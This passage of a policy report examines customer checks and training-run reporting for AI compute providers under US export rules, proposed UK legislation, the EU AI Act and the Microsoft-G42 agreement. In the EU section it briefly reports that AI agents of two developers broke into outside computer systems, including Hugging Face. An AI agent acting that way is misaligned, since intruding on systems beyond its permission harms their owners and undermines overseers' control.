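The most explicit customer checks in any of these texts apply to sales to China. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China and Macau, and began considering applications case by case. The Federal Register (2026) lists what the exporter must certify. For example, exports of a chip model to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received, measured by total processing performance, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment.

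Several of the conditions concern remote access:

- The buyer must describe its KYC procedures for keeping out military users, weapons programmes and parties on US restricted lists, and the exporter must pass the description to BIS.
- The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, including companies elsewhere whose parents are in those places.
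- A buyer that rents out the chips may not give the barred parties access to models trained on them, or transfer the weights of such models to anyone it did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.

The list would give BIS more information than the certificate that the Framework required from favoured countries. It names customers, whatever the size of their rental, and takes their parent companies into account. But it covers only the users intended at the time of the application, and the rule sets no schedule for updating it. The rule does not require an estimate of how much compute each customer will use, or a report when one starts a large training run. The list also omits users from all other countries.

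The checks also rely on companies with an interest in the sale. The Chinese buyer tells the exporter who its customers will be, and the exporter tells BIS. BIS says it will routinely confirm the accuracy of the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. It does not require the buyer to accept on-site reviews, and it does not ask the Chinese government for assurances. The 2024 programme included both, although it was for countries with much better relations with Washington.

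The rule applies only to exports from the United States to users inside China and Macau. BIS still presumes that it will deny a licence if a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia. A Chinese cloud company may therefore face formal KYC requirements for H200s in Shanghai, while an independent Japanese provider renting more powerful chips to Chinese customers had no comparable requirement before November 2026.

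### A substitute for national schemes

Conditions of sale could help a host country build its own KYC scheme. A validated data centre would already have a customer list, staff who check identities and several years of records. The host government could pass a short law requiring the operator to send it that list, and the operator would already have paid most of the cost. Conditions also work in countries that are years away from legislating, and an operator that badly wants chips will agree to them quickly.

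As BIS designed them, though, the customer checks mainly took the place of national schemes. The customer lists went to the US government, and none of the rules provided for sharing them with the host government. If a Malaysian operator had reported that a Chinese company was renting half its chips, the Malaysian government would have learned of it only if the operator or the US government chose to tell it. A separate agreement between the two governments could have fixed this, but the rules did not require one.

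Coverage would also have been narrower than under a national law, and enforcement weaker. The promise by buyers in favoured countries applied only to chips received under that exception, so an operator could rent out its older chips on any terms it liked. BIS can cancel an operator's approval, refuse it more chips and impose penalties, but if the operator refuses to let American officials in, they need the host government to compel access.

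The United States can also easily withdraw such conditions. A government that had spent the spring of 2025 preparing assurances in return for a larger quota would have lost that prospect in May, when the US announced the withdrawal in a press release. US rules would also not have required a company to keep using a customer-checking system it had built to qualify as a national validated end user. After that, other governments had good reason to wait before changing their laws to fit a US export programme.

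The Framework may even have weakened the case for legislation in the countries where Egan and Heim had most hoped for it. Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Germany and France were all in the favoured group. Their companies could buy as many chips as they liked in return for a signed promise, and their governments did not have to do anything more. The United States had given these countries full access at the start, so it had no larger quota left to offer them. They would have to want the information for their own purposes before they made compute providers identify customers and report large training runs.

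## The United Kingdom: a proposal made early and not adopted

Researchers asked the British government for customer checks and training-run reports several months before Egan and Heim published their plan for the United States. In March 2023, an independent panel published the Future of Compute Review, which advised the government on how much computing power the country needed. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues called the review a "missed opportunity" because it did not address how to govern the use of that power. The five signatories included Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, and two researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, one of whom was Heim.

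### What the researchers asked for

Whittlestone and colleagues wanted AI companies to report "training runs above a certain (very high) threshold", and perhaps later to apply for a licence. Companies could start with a voluntary pilot. Compute providers would have to run KYC checks on customers who used very large amounts of compute for AI. A provider might check customers against blacklists, or investigate whether its chips could contribute to human rights abuses. The signatories expected the checks to add little work for providers because they would affect only "a handful of customers".

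The developer would therefore report the training run, and the provider would check the customer. Officials could have compared the two sets of information, although the four-page response does not discuss this. It also gives no threshold in FLOP, names no regulator and does not cover British companies that train models abroad, so officials would have had to work out most of the policy themselves.

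The panel may never have considered KYC. Before it reported, a group led by CLTR had urged the government, in evidence titled *Future of compute review*, to manage the risks of compute-intensive AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had also made a submission about those risks and recommended working with allies to secure the supply of chips. In their later response, Whittlestone and colleagues refer readers to CLTR's evidence for details of training-run reports, but they cite neither submission for KYC. The panel acknowledged in a short paragraph that compute-intensive AI poses "novel risks" but made no practical recommendations about them.

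The government acted on the panel's advice to spend more, promising about £900 million in its March 2023 budget for a very large supercomputer and a national AI Research Resource. Whittlestone and colleagues had suggested that researchers who wanted more of this public computing power should meet stricter conditions, which the government could have imposed without a new law. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips about as fast as H100s, enough to complete a training run as large as 10^25 FLOP in about 53 days at 40 per cent utilisation. But the government already knows who uses public machines, because researchers apply for time on them, while it has no such information about the customers of private providers.

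### A promised law for developers

Later in March 2023, the Conservative government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators. In the consultation on it, the government asked whether measuring compute could help govern foundation models. This was close to the researchers' idea, but the government did not propose a duty on compute providers in the consultation.

At the Bletchley Park summit that November, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models, and Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute. The institute can learn a lot about a model this way, but only if the developer cooperates. Testing does not give officials an independent way to find out that an unknown company is training a model.

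After winning the July 2024 election, Labour promised to seek legislation placing requirements on developers of the most powerful models, according to UKTN's *King’s Speech* (2024). The law firm Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* reported rumours that the Conservatives had already been working on a law. Many people had expected that law to make developers' voluntary safety assessments compulsory.

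No bill followed. The privacy association IAPP (2026) noted that the King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's next programme of laws, did not include one. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) wrote that the government had chosen to deal with AI through reforms in particular sectors. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that by July, Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and the new government had disbanded the department responsible for science and technology. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go.

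Ministers then said different things within two months. On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). By 2 December, the government wanted an international agreement first and hoped to use its 2027 G20 presidency to get one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Four days later, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, Constantin reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could* (2026).

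Members of Parliament had just asked for much more in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November 2026 by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The report listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of mandatory incident reports and insufficient controls on training. Checks by compute providers could help with controls on training. The committee also suggested that developers might need a legal duty to prevent harm, but noted that most leading developers are American or Chinese and beyond the reach of British law. British law does cover compute providers with data centres in Britain, regardless of who rents the chips.

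### What data centres will have to report

Britain is about to regulate data centres, but for a different purpose. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill extends to them the rules that protect essential services, such as hospitals and water supplies, from cyberattacks and other failures. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December.

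The bill covers data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 1 megawatt can power about 800 of the chips. They would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, so the bill covers practically every commercial site where a customer could train a very large model. The in-house limit is less suitable, because a developer with its own data centre just below 10 megawatts could run almost 8,000 H100s and reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over five weeks.

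Operators must manage risks to their systems and report to Ofcom, the communications regulator. A minister told a Commons committee that the thresholds would spare smaller operators unnecessary burdens, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) describes what regulated companies would have to report after an incident. This is very different from what a KYC scheme would collect.

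| | Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | KYC and reporting scheme |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | An incident that disrupts the service or threatens its security | A high-risk customer or a very large training run |
| What the report contains | The company, the service affected, and the nature and effects of the incident | The customer, its owners, the chips used and the estimated FLOP |
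| Deadline | First notice within 24 hours, full report within 72 | 15 days in the US draft rule of 2024 |
| Who receives it | The regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre | A national compute office |
| What the provider must know about customers | Which ones the incident has probably harmed, and how to contact them | Who they are and who owns them |

After the full report, the company must "identify" the customers that the incident has probably harmed and tell them about it. It can pick them out of its own customer list without verifying that the names are real.

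Suppose a Chinese developer sets up a British shell company and rents 10,000 H100s for a month. The data centre's operator has to report only if something goes wrong. If a fire shuts the site, the operator will tell Ofcom within a day and write to the shell company, but Ofcom still will not know who owns the company or what it was training.

Gowling WLG expects the new duties to depend on further regulations and codes of practice, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) expected the bill to take full effect by 2028.

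### Attempts to add AI to the bill

Several amendments would have put AI-specific duties on data centres. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed letting the government shut them down in an AI emergency (Computer Weekly, *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*). Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron proposed a similar clause in the Lords (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). Data centres used for training or running AI would have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular emergency exercises. Operators who failed to do so could have faced up to two years in prison.

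This is the British proposal closest to a duty on compute providers, and it goes further than KYC in one respect, since the government could stop a training run. But it would not have made operators identify their customers, so in an emergency officials might have known which building to shut down but not whose model was running there.

Other amendments dealt with data centres' owners and suppliers. MPs debated a review of foreign state ownership of regulated companies, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). In UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), the government proposed a power to stop regulated companies from using a supplier that threatens national security, and possibly to make them refer certain deals to ministers first. Ministers could use this power to block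 a data centre's purchase of risky equipment, but it does not address the risk that the data centre will rent its chips to the wrong customer.

In October 2026, the government also proposed powers over AI developers. In a critical commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) explains that a developer anywhere in the world could count as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company used its model. The government could then inspect the developer and require tests. As Smith describes it, the power depends on who uses the finished model. Renting chips in a British data centre would probably not bring a developer under this power, because it makes the developer the data centre's customer rather than its supplier.

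### What the government has refused

The government has explicitly rejected some AI measures. In September 2026, it declined to support Sobel's separate bill to ban superintelligent AI but was exploring narrower action, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That month it also rejected the emergency shutdown power. It reasoned that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relayed the BBC's reporting. In December, Reynolds rejected mandatory independent testing of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

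The government has apparently never published a decision on whether to make compute providers check their customers, or explained why it has not acted on the 2023 proposal. It may have considered the idea privately and dropped it, or it may never have given it much attention. The reasons ministers give for restraint on AI in general therefore only suggest how they might respond to the proposal.

### Reasons for restraint

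Economic growth is the most obvious reason. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* presents computing power as a way to attract investment and strengthen the country's own capabilities. A government competing for data centres will hesitate to give them duties that other countries do not impose. Egan and Heim predicted in 2023 that Britain would be very sensitive to the cost of regulation. According to Westminster Brief, the government's spokesperson said "We regulate only where we must" when presenting the cyber bill to Parliament.

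Britain also depends on foreign models. Smith cites GovAI research that found developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. She blames regulatory friction. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so other laws or commercial decisions must have caused developers to delay or withhold models there. The figures are also weak evidence against KYC, because a check on who rents chips in Britain gives an American developer no obvious reason to withhold a finished model from British users.

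Britain has few large compute providers of its own, so a KYC duty would fall heavily on American companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. The US government might object if these companies had to give the British government information about American customers. Ministers have reason to care about such an objection because, according to the Cabinet Office, the AI Security Institute began testing the latest models in October 2026 after work with developers and the US government.

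Agreements between the United Kingdom and the United States encourage cooperation but do not require compute providers to check their customers. In April 2024, the two countries' AI safety institutes agreed to test models together. The Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025 covers AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, but it is not legally binding, so it could not have imposed duties on compute providers. The United States suspended work on the deal that December during a wider trade dispute. Britain also joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group, which does not require customer checks either.

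The argument for following American policy was strongest in 2025, when the United States had no active plan for such checks. Since November 2026, American rules have restricted Chinese companies' remote access to controlled chips, including those in British data centres. A British law requiring operators to verify their customers would now help enforce those rules, though reports on American customers would still be sensitive.

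### What Britain could gain

A British scheme would give the government information it currently gets only if developers volunteer it. It should cost little, since few customers would need a full check and the cyber bill will already put Ofcom in contact with the operators of nearly all the relevant commercial sites.

Reynolds's objection is also weaker here, because a country can find out who is using the data centres on its own soil even if it can do little to control models that companies develop abroad. Britain could also show other governments a working example during its G20 presidency, which would be more persuasive than asking them to adopt a scheme it had not tried.

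The benefit would be small at first, because the scheme would reveal only training that takes place in Britain, and most leading developers are based elsewhere. Developers with something to hide could train their models in another country. The case for a light scheme is still good, because it would cost little and such a duty is easier to write into contracts before large new data centres open than after. A licence for every large training run would be much harder to justify, because it could delay legitimate customers and give them a reason to go elsewhere.

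Britain would probably need a new law, since the cyber bill is meant to protect systems from disruption. It would also need wider arrangements for sharing what it learned. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government proposed in October 2026 that information under the bill be shared internationally only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). If the same limit applied to customer records, Britain could compare its records with Germany's or America's, but not with those of Japan, Singapore, Malaysia or the Gulf states.

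## The European Union: duties on model developers, not on compute providers

The European Union already collects some of the information that a British scheme would produce, but from the companies that develop AI models. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, a developer must notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. The company that rents out the chips does not have to report the training run or check who the customer is.

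### What developers must report

The Act presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause serious harm across the EU. The threshold is a tenth of the one in President Biden's 2023 order. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known" that it will.

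The two-week period for notifying the Commission will often start before training does. Developers reserve chips well before a large run and can predict its size, so the Commission's guidelines extend the duty to the planning phase (PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the passage). Reaching 10^25 FLOP with 10,000 H100s takes about 29 days, so a developer that planned such a run from the start should have notified the Commission weeks before reaching that total.

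The notification must give the estimated compute and the method of calculation, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The guidelines describe two methods. One is the formula based on chip-hours that a compute provider would use. The other starts from the design of the model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

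Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments in its training data. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so this method gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A compute provider could not use this method because it sees neither number. To use the first method, it may have to guess the utilisation. The developer knows all these figures, so an honest developer's report will be more accurate than a provider's.

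Developer reports also deal better with structuring, because the threshold applies to all the compute that went into a model. A developer that trains for three weeks with each of three providers has to add up the three totals.

According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out the original figure and the model already poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. The 10,000 H100s would reach that threshold in about ten days.

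A developer can argue in its notification that its model does not pose systemic risk despite its size. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, but it first has to find out that the model exists.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers of new models have had these duties since 2 August 2025. Those with models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

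The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could therefore be fined up to €3 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the market.

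The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a July 2026 law that simplifies the AI Act, did not delay these powers. It postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. None of these changes affects the 10^25 threshold or the two-week deadline.

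The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says the Commission prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers, still sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. More than 30 developers received one, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act a más de 30* (2026). Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others covered copyright and transparency.

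The Commission then put more pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, two American developers whose AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a spokesman said the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases. By late November, the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

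These incidents revealed a weakness in relying on developers. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's attack on the AI platform Hugging Face from a company blog post. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three European civil-society groups, two members of the Parliament and several researchers argued more broadly that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about matters such as compute use. Compute providers' billing records would be an obvious check, but the Act's requests for information go to developers.

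### The training runs that the Act misses

The AI Act regulates what companies sell or release in the EU. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The duty to notify therefore depends on where the developer intends to offer the model, whereas a duty on compute providers would depend on where the chips are.

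| Training run | Does the AI Act require the developer to notify? | Would checks by compute providers in the EU reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| An American company trains in Texas and sells the model in Europe | Yes | No |
| A French company trains in France and sells the model in Europe | Yes | Yes |
| A Chinese company trains in Finland and offers the model only in China | No | Yes |
| A company trains in Germany and uses the model only for its own research | Usually not | Yes |
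| A contractor trains a model in Italy only for the armed forces | Probably not | Yes, unless the law exempted it |
| A developer splits a run among three European providers and sells the model in Europe | Yes | Only if someone compares the records |

The Finnish example is the most relevant to an allied scheme. Suppose a company from Shenzhen rents 10,000 H100s near Helsinki for two months, trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and sends the weights home. It has no duty to notify because it has placed nothing on the EU market. The duty would apply if it later released the model in the EU, possibly a year after training ended. Under the US remote-access rule of November 2026, the Finnish operator might need an American licence for the rental, in which case the US government could know more than the Finnish government about who was using the data centre.

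The first row shows why European officials may not be very concerned about this gap. The developers of most leading models train them in the United States and want European customers. The AI Act gives the EU information about those training runs, which no European KYC scheme could do.

### Earlier European rules on identifying business customers

The EU already requires some internet businesses to check their customers, though not to govern AI. The Digital Services Act of 2022 makes online marketplaces identify the traders who sell to consumers through them. A marketplace must collect the trader's name, address, contact details, payment account, any trade register number, and a copy of an identity document or its electronic equivalent. It must make its best efforts to check this information, for example against free official databases, and keep the records until six months after its contract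 with the trader ends. Small marketplaces are exempt.

While lawmakers were negotiating the Act, brand owners and the film, music and publishing industries campaigned under the name "Know Your Business Customer" to extend the checks to other internet services, including hosting companies. They argued that sellers of counterfeits and operators of pirate sites could rent servers under false names. Critics worried about costs for small hosting companies and the loss of anonymity online. The final Act limits the checks to marketplaces.

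If the campaign had succeeded, European cloud companies would probably have had to verify their business customers by 2024. They would have verified only identity, using checks designed for web shops that do not trace beneficial owners, so a shell company with genuine papers could have passed. The campaign's defeat is weak evidence of how lawmakers would treat a scheme for AI, because the campaign wanted checks on millions of ordinary business customers, while a compute scheme could start with a few dozen.

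The EU went further with domain names. NIS2, its 2022 cybersecurity directive, requires the companies that register them to keep accurate records of each holder's name, email address and telephone number. The companies must also have and publish procedures for verifying the records, and answer justified requests for the data within 72 hours. This is a light KYC duty, which lawmakers accepted because police and security researchers needed to know who was behind fraudulent websites.

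NIS2 also covers cloud and data-centre companies. Much like Britain's cyber bill, it requires them to protect their systems and report serious incidents. It does not require them to verify their customers. It also provides for an EU register of these companies, which regulators could use to find the businesses they need to supervise under a compute scheme.

NIS2 also shows how slowly countries can put such a rule into effect. Member states had to write it into national law by October 2024, and that November the Commission began proceedings against 23 of the 27 for failing to do so fully. A KYC scheme would work better as a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, because customers could otherwise rent chips in whichever country legislated last.

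### What EU law forbids and what it makes harder

EU law does not stop European governments from making compute providers verify their customers. The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation already requires banks and many other businesses to carry out much heavier checks on theirs. Lawmakers based that regulation on the treaty article about the internal market, which is also the main basis of the AI Act. They could probably use the same article for rules on compute providers, since different national rules would distort competition between data centres.

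Sharing the records with governments outside the EU raises harder questions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about people and generally does not cover information about companies. It therefore applies to the names, birth dates and passport numbers of a customer's owners, but usually not to the customer's company name, the number of chips it rents or its estimated FLOP total.

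| Step | Position under EU law | What would make it possible |
|---|---|---|
| A provider must verify its largest customers and keep records | Allowed | An EU or national law setting out the duty and its limits |
| Offices in two EU countries compare those records | Allowed | The same law, with a defined purpose |
| A European office sends owners' personal details to a US agency | Allowed only with safeguards | A binding agreement between the governments, in most cases |
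| A provider in the EU sends those details to a US agency only because American law orders it to | Forbidden | An international agreement, or one of the GDPR's narrow exceptions |
| The Commission decides which customers threaten a country's security | Outside the EU's powers | A decision by the country itself |

The 2023 EU-US Data Privacy Framework does not solve this problem, because it covers data transfers to American companies that promise to follow certain privacy rules, not transfers to US agencies. A European branch could lawfully send customer details to its American parent under the framework, and the US government could then demand them from the parent. The European Court of Justice struck down the two earlier arrangements partly because the US government could access transferred data.

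The EU's Data Act of 2023 also gives company records some protection. It requires cloud providers to take steps to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU where this would conflict with European law. A provider with an American order for a list of its European customers would need legal advice before complying, although the Act does not make every disclosure illegal.

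The EU's agreement with the United States on payment records shows that an agreement on compute is possible and how long it can take. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury secretly obtained records of international payments from SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks. Newspapers revealed this in 2006. In February 2010 the European Parliament rejected an agreement to permit the transfers, and in July it accepted a second one under which Europol, the EU's police agency, checks each American request. An agreement on compute would cover far fewer people, but its supporters could not point to a terrorist attack to justify it.

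Tracing a customer's real owners has also become a little harder. In 2022 the European Court of Justice struck down the rule that gave the general public access to registers of beneficial owners. Banks can still consult the registers because the law requires them to check their customers. A compute law would need to give providers the same access.

Another obstacle is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the AI Act, in the text published by ETO, does not affect their powers in this area. The EU could create a KYC duty to supervise AI risks or protect the single market. But national agencies would have to judge whether a particular customer worked for a foreign army, and they might not share their reasons with the Commission or each other.

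Export controls are similarly divided. The EU has a common list of sensitive goods, software and technology, but each country grants or refuses its own licences, and there is no European equivalent of BIS. The list was not designed for chip rentals, and adding a control on remote access would require agreement at EU level. But a country could act alone on grounds of public security, as the Netherlands did with chip-making equipment in 2023.

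Sanctions offer a more unified route. In October 2025 the EU banned European companies from supplying certain AI and high-performance computing services to Russia, so a cloud company needs some idea of whether a large customer is Russian. But the ban does not set a standard identity check or require companies to report training runs. All 27 governments had to agree to it, and they would be much less likely to agree on similar sanctions against China.

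### The 2025 promise to match American security requirements

In a joint statement on trade of 21 August 2025, the EU said that it planned to work with the United States to adopt and maintain technology security requirements in line with American ones, to prevent technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States said that it would try to make chip exports easier once the requirements were in place. The EU also said that it planned to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres.

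A KYC duty would fit this description well, but the statement does not mention customer checks, cloud services or training runs, and it is not legally binding. The EU could try to satisfy it by tightening controls on chip resale instead. It is unclear which American requirements Europe was supposed to match, because BIS had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Framework three months earlier and had not replaced it.

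The EU has apparently not adopted any such requirements since, and public follow-up to the statement has mostly concerned tariffs. The United States had also given up its best incentive, because companies in all 27 member states could order chips without a licence once BIS stopped enforcing the Framework. The remote-access rule of November 2026 makes the statement clearer, because the United States now has a requirement for rentals that the EU could copy.

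### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would be the obvious place for a European KYC duty. The Commission proposed it on 3 June, and it was still before the Parliament and the member states in December. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years by speeding up permits and supporting selected projects. It also wants public bodies to rely less on foreign clouds.

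The proposal does not include a duty to identify cloud customers. Its table of the information that companies and governments would send one another lists neither customer identities nor training runs. The Commission would monitor how much computing capacity the EU has and needs, but not who uses it. Cloud companies that wanted to sell to the public sector would provide evidence about their own ownership, staff and security.

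The proposal stems from the Commission's concern about who provides cloud services, whereas US officials worry about who uses them. Three foreign companies hold more than 70 per cent of the European cloud market, and the share of EU providers fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022. The Commission fears that a foreign government could order these companies to hand over European data or cut off a service.

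It therefore proposes four levels of assurance for cloud services used by public bodies, which Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) summarises. At level 1, the provider must have an establishment in the EU and keep customers' data there. Level 2 adds an independent audit and protection against foreign influence. From level 3, a foreign country or company generally may not control the provider. Level 4 has the strictest requirements and is for the most sensitive work.

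The Commission could make an exception at level 3 for providers from a trusted country, but the conditions would be awkward for the United States. The country must not be able to force providers to hand over data in ways that conflict with the Data Act, or to enforce sanctions or similar measures that are not legitimate under EU or national law.

An American rule that made US cloud companies report or refuse customers of their European data centres could count against the companies under both conditions. If the EU adopted a matching duty, they could comply with European law instead, and the exception for legitimate measures might apply. American cloud companies could therefore have a commercial reason to support a European KYC law. That reason is limited because the assurance levels apply to sales to public bodies, not to private customers.

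Most of the debate has been about market access. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several European groups support the proposal, but other groups, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), which the digital-policy think tank wrote with a legal scholar, argues instead that the rules would probably leave Europe's dependence on foreign providers unchanged.

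### Does Europe need customer checks as well?

The case for relying on developers is fairly strong. They can report their compute use more accurately than compute providers can, and they know what safety tests they have done. Large developers want to sell in Europe, so the threat of losing that market gives them a good reason to comply. The EU gets this information without collecting passport numbers. As in Britain, an additional duty on compute providers would fall mainly on American cloud companies and add costs just as the EU is trying to attract data centres.

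These arguments apply to companies that want to do business openly in Europe, but not to a developer that uses European chips and sells elsewhere, or one that understates its training compute to stay below 10^25 FLOP. In those cases, the compute provider is still what Egan and Heim call a "natural checkpoint". The Centre for Future Generations' *Strengthening AI trustworthiness* makes a wider argument for governing compute, which it considers the most likely way for rival countries to check each other's compliance with AI agreements. The EU is seeking a global agreement on AI through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and would be in a better position to propose checks on compute if it could already carry them out at home.

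The two kinds of duty could also work together. In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) suggest that developers report to their own governments, governments share selected information, and cloud companies only confirm that a developer has reported. They think this would ease French AI experts' concerns about sovereignty and trade secrets under the American plan. The EU already has the first part of this system, reporting by developers.

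The EU could add the last part by requiring compute providers to ask any customer approaching 10^25 FLOP for proof that it has notified the Commission. A customer with proof would need no further check. If a customer said it was exempt because it would not release the model in Europe, it would have to identify its beneficial owners, and the provider would report the rental to an office in the host country. The company from Shenzhen would then appear in Finnish records before its training finished. The office would still have to uncover shell companies and recognise customers that had nothing to notify because they had trained many small models.

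A duty this narrow seems worth the burden, since it would affect few customers and let the AI Office check developers' figures. Making providers report every large customer would be harder to defend, because it would mostly repeat what developers already tell the Commission. Lawmakers could add the narrow version to the Cloud and AI Development Act while they are still negotiating it. They would have to persuade governments that want new data centres built quickly, some of which are competing with the Gulf states for the same investment.

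## The Gulf states: customer checks in exchange for chips

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, which compete with Europe for data centres, have both accepted customer checks in exchange for American chips. No European government requires these checks. They come from company agreements and US export licences, because neither Gulf state appears to have a law that makes compute providers verify their customers or report large training runs. Much of the detail is secret, including what operators must find out about their customers and which government they must tell.

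### The Microsoft-G42 agreement

G42, the UAE's leading AI company, used to own shares in Chinese technology firms such as ByteDance and run data centres with Huawei equipment. Those ties made the US government reluctant to license exports of advanced chips to it. G42 sold its Chinese holdings in November 2023. A company representative later said it had also scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, according to *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS.

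In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. Microsoft (2024) announced that a binding "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" would govern the partnership. Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, which consulted the US and UAE governments and members of the US Congress on the draft. Microsoft (2025) lists KYC among the areas in which both companies must meet or exceed American standards, although the United States had no binding KYC rule for cloud companies.

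The companies have apparently not published the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether it requires them to trace beneficial owners. The best public evidence is the CSIS report, which draws on a visit to the UAE in late 2024 and on some of G42's internal documents. These documents described "rigorous" KYC requirements, with particular attention to customers who train frontier models. G42 also had to keep records, exclude companies on the Entity List and tell BIS if it broke a licence condition. It reportedly needed Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or armed forces, which gave a private company a veto over some of G42's most sensitive customers.

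A G42 executive told the visitors that compliance had made the company's costs too high and that it was losing customers to less strict competitors. This is rare direct evidence for Egan and Heim's fear that customers would leave, but the complaint included no names or numbers and came from a company that wanted easier access to chips. It also suggests that the customers left over price rather than privacy. The executive wanted the United States to standardise the requirements and apply them to companies worldwide.

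Microsoft's own data centres in the UAE would probably produce few training-run reports. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in October 2024 that the company was turning away customers who wanted raw chips for training, because demand for running finished models was so high.

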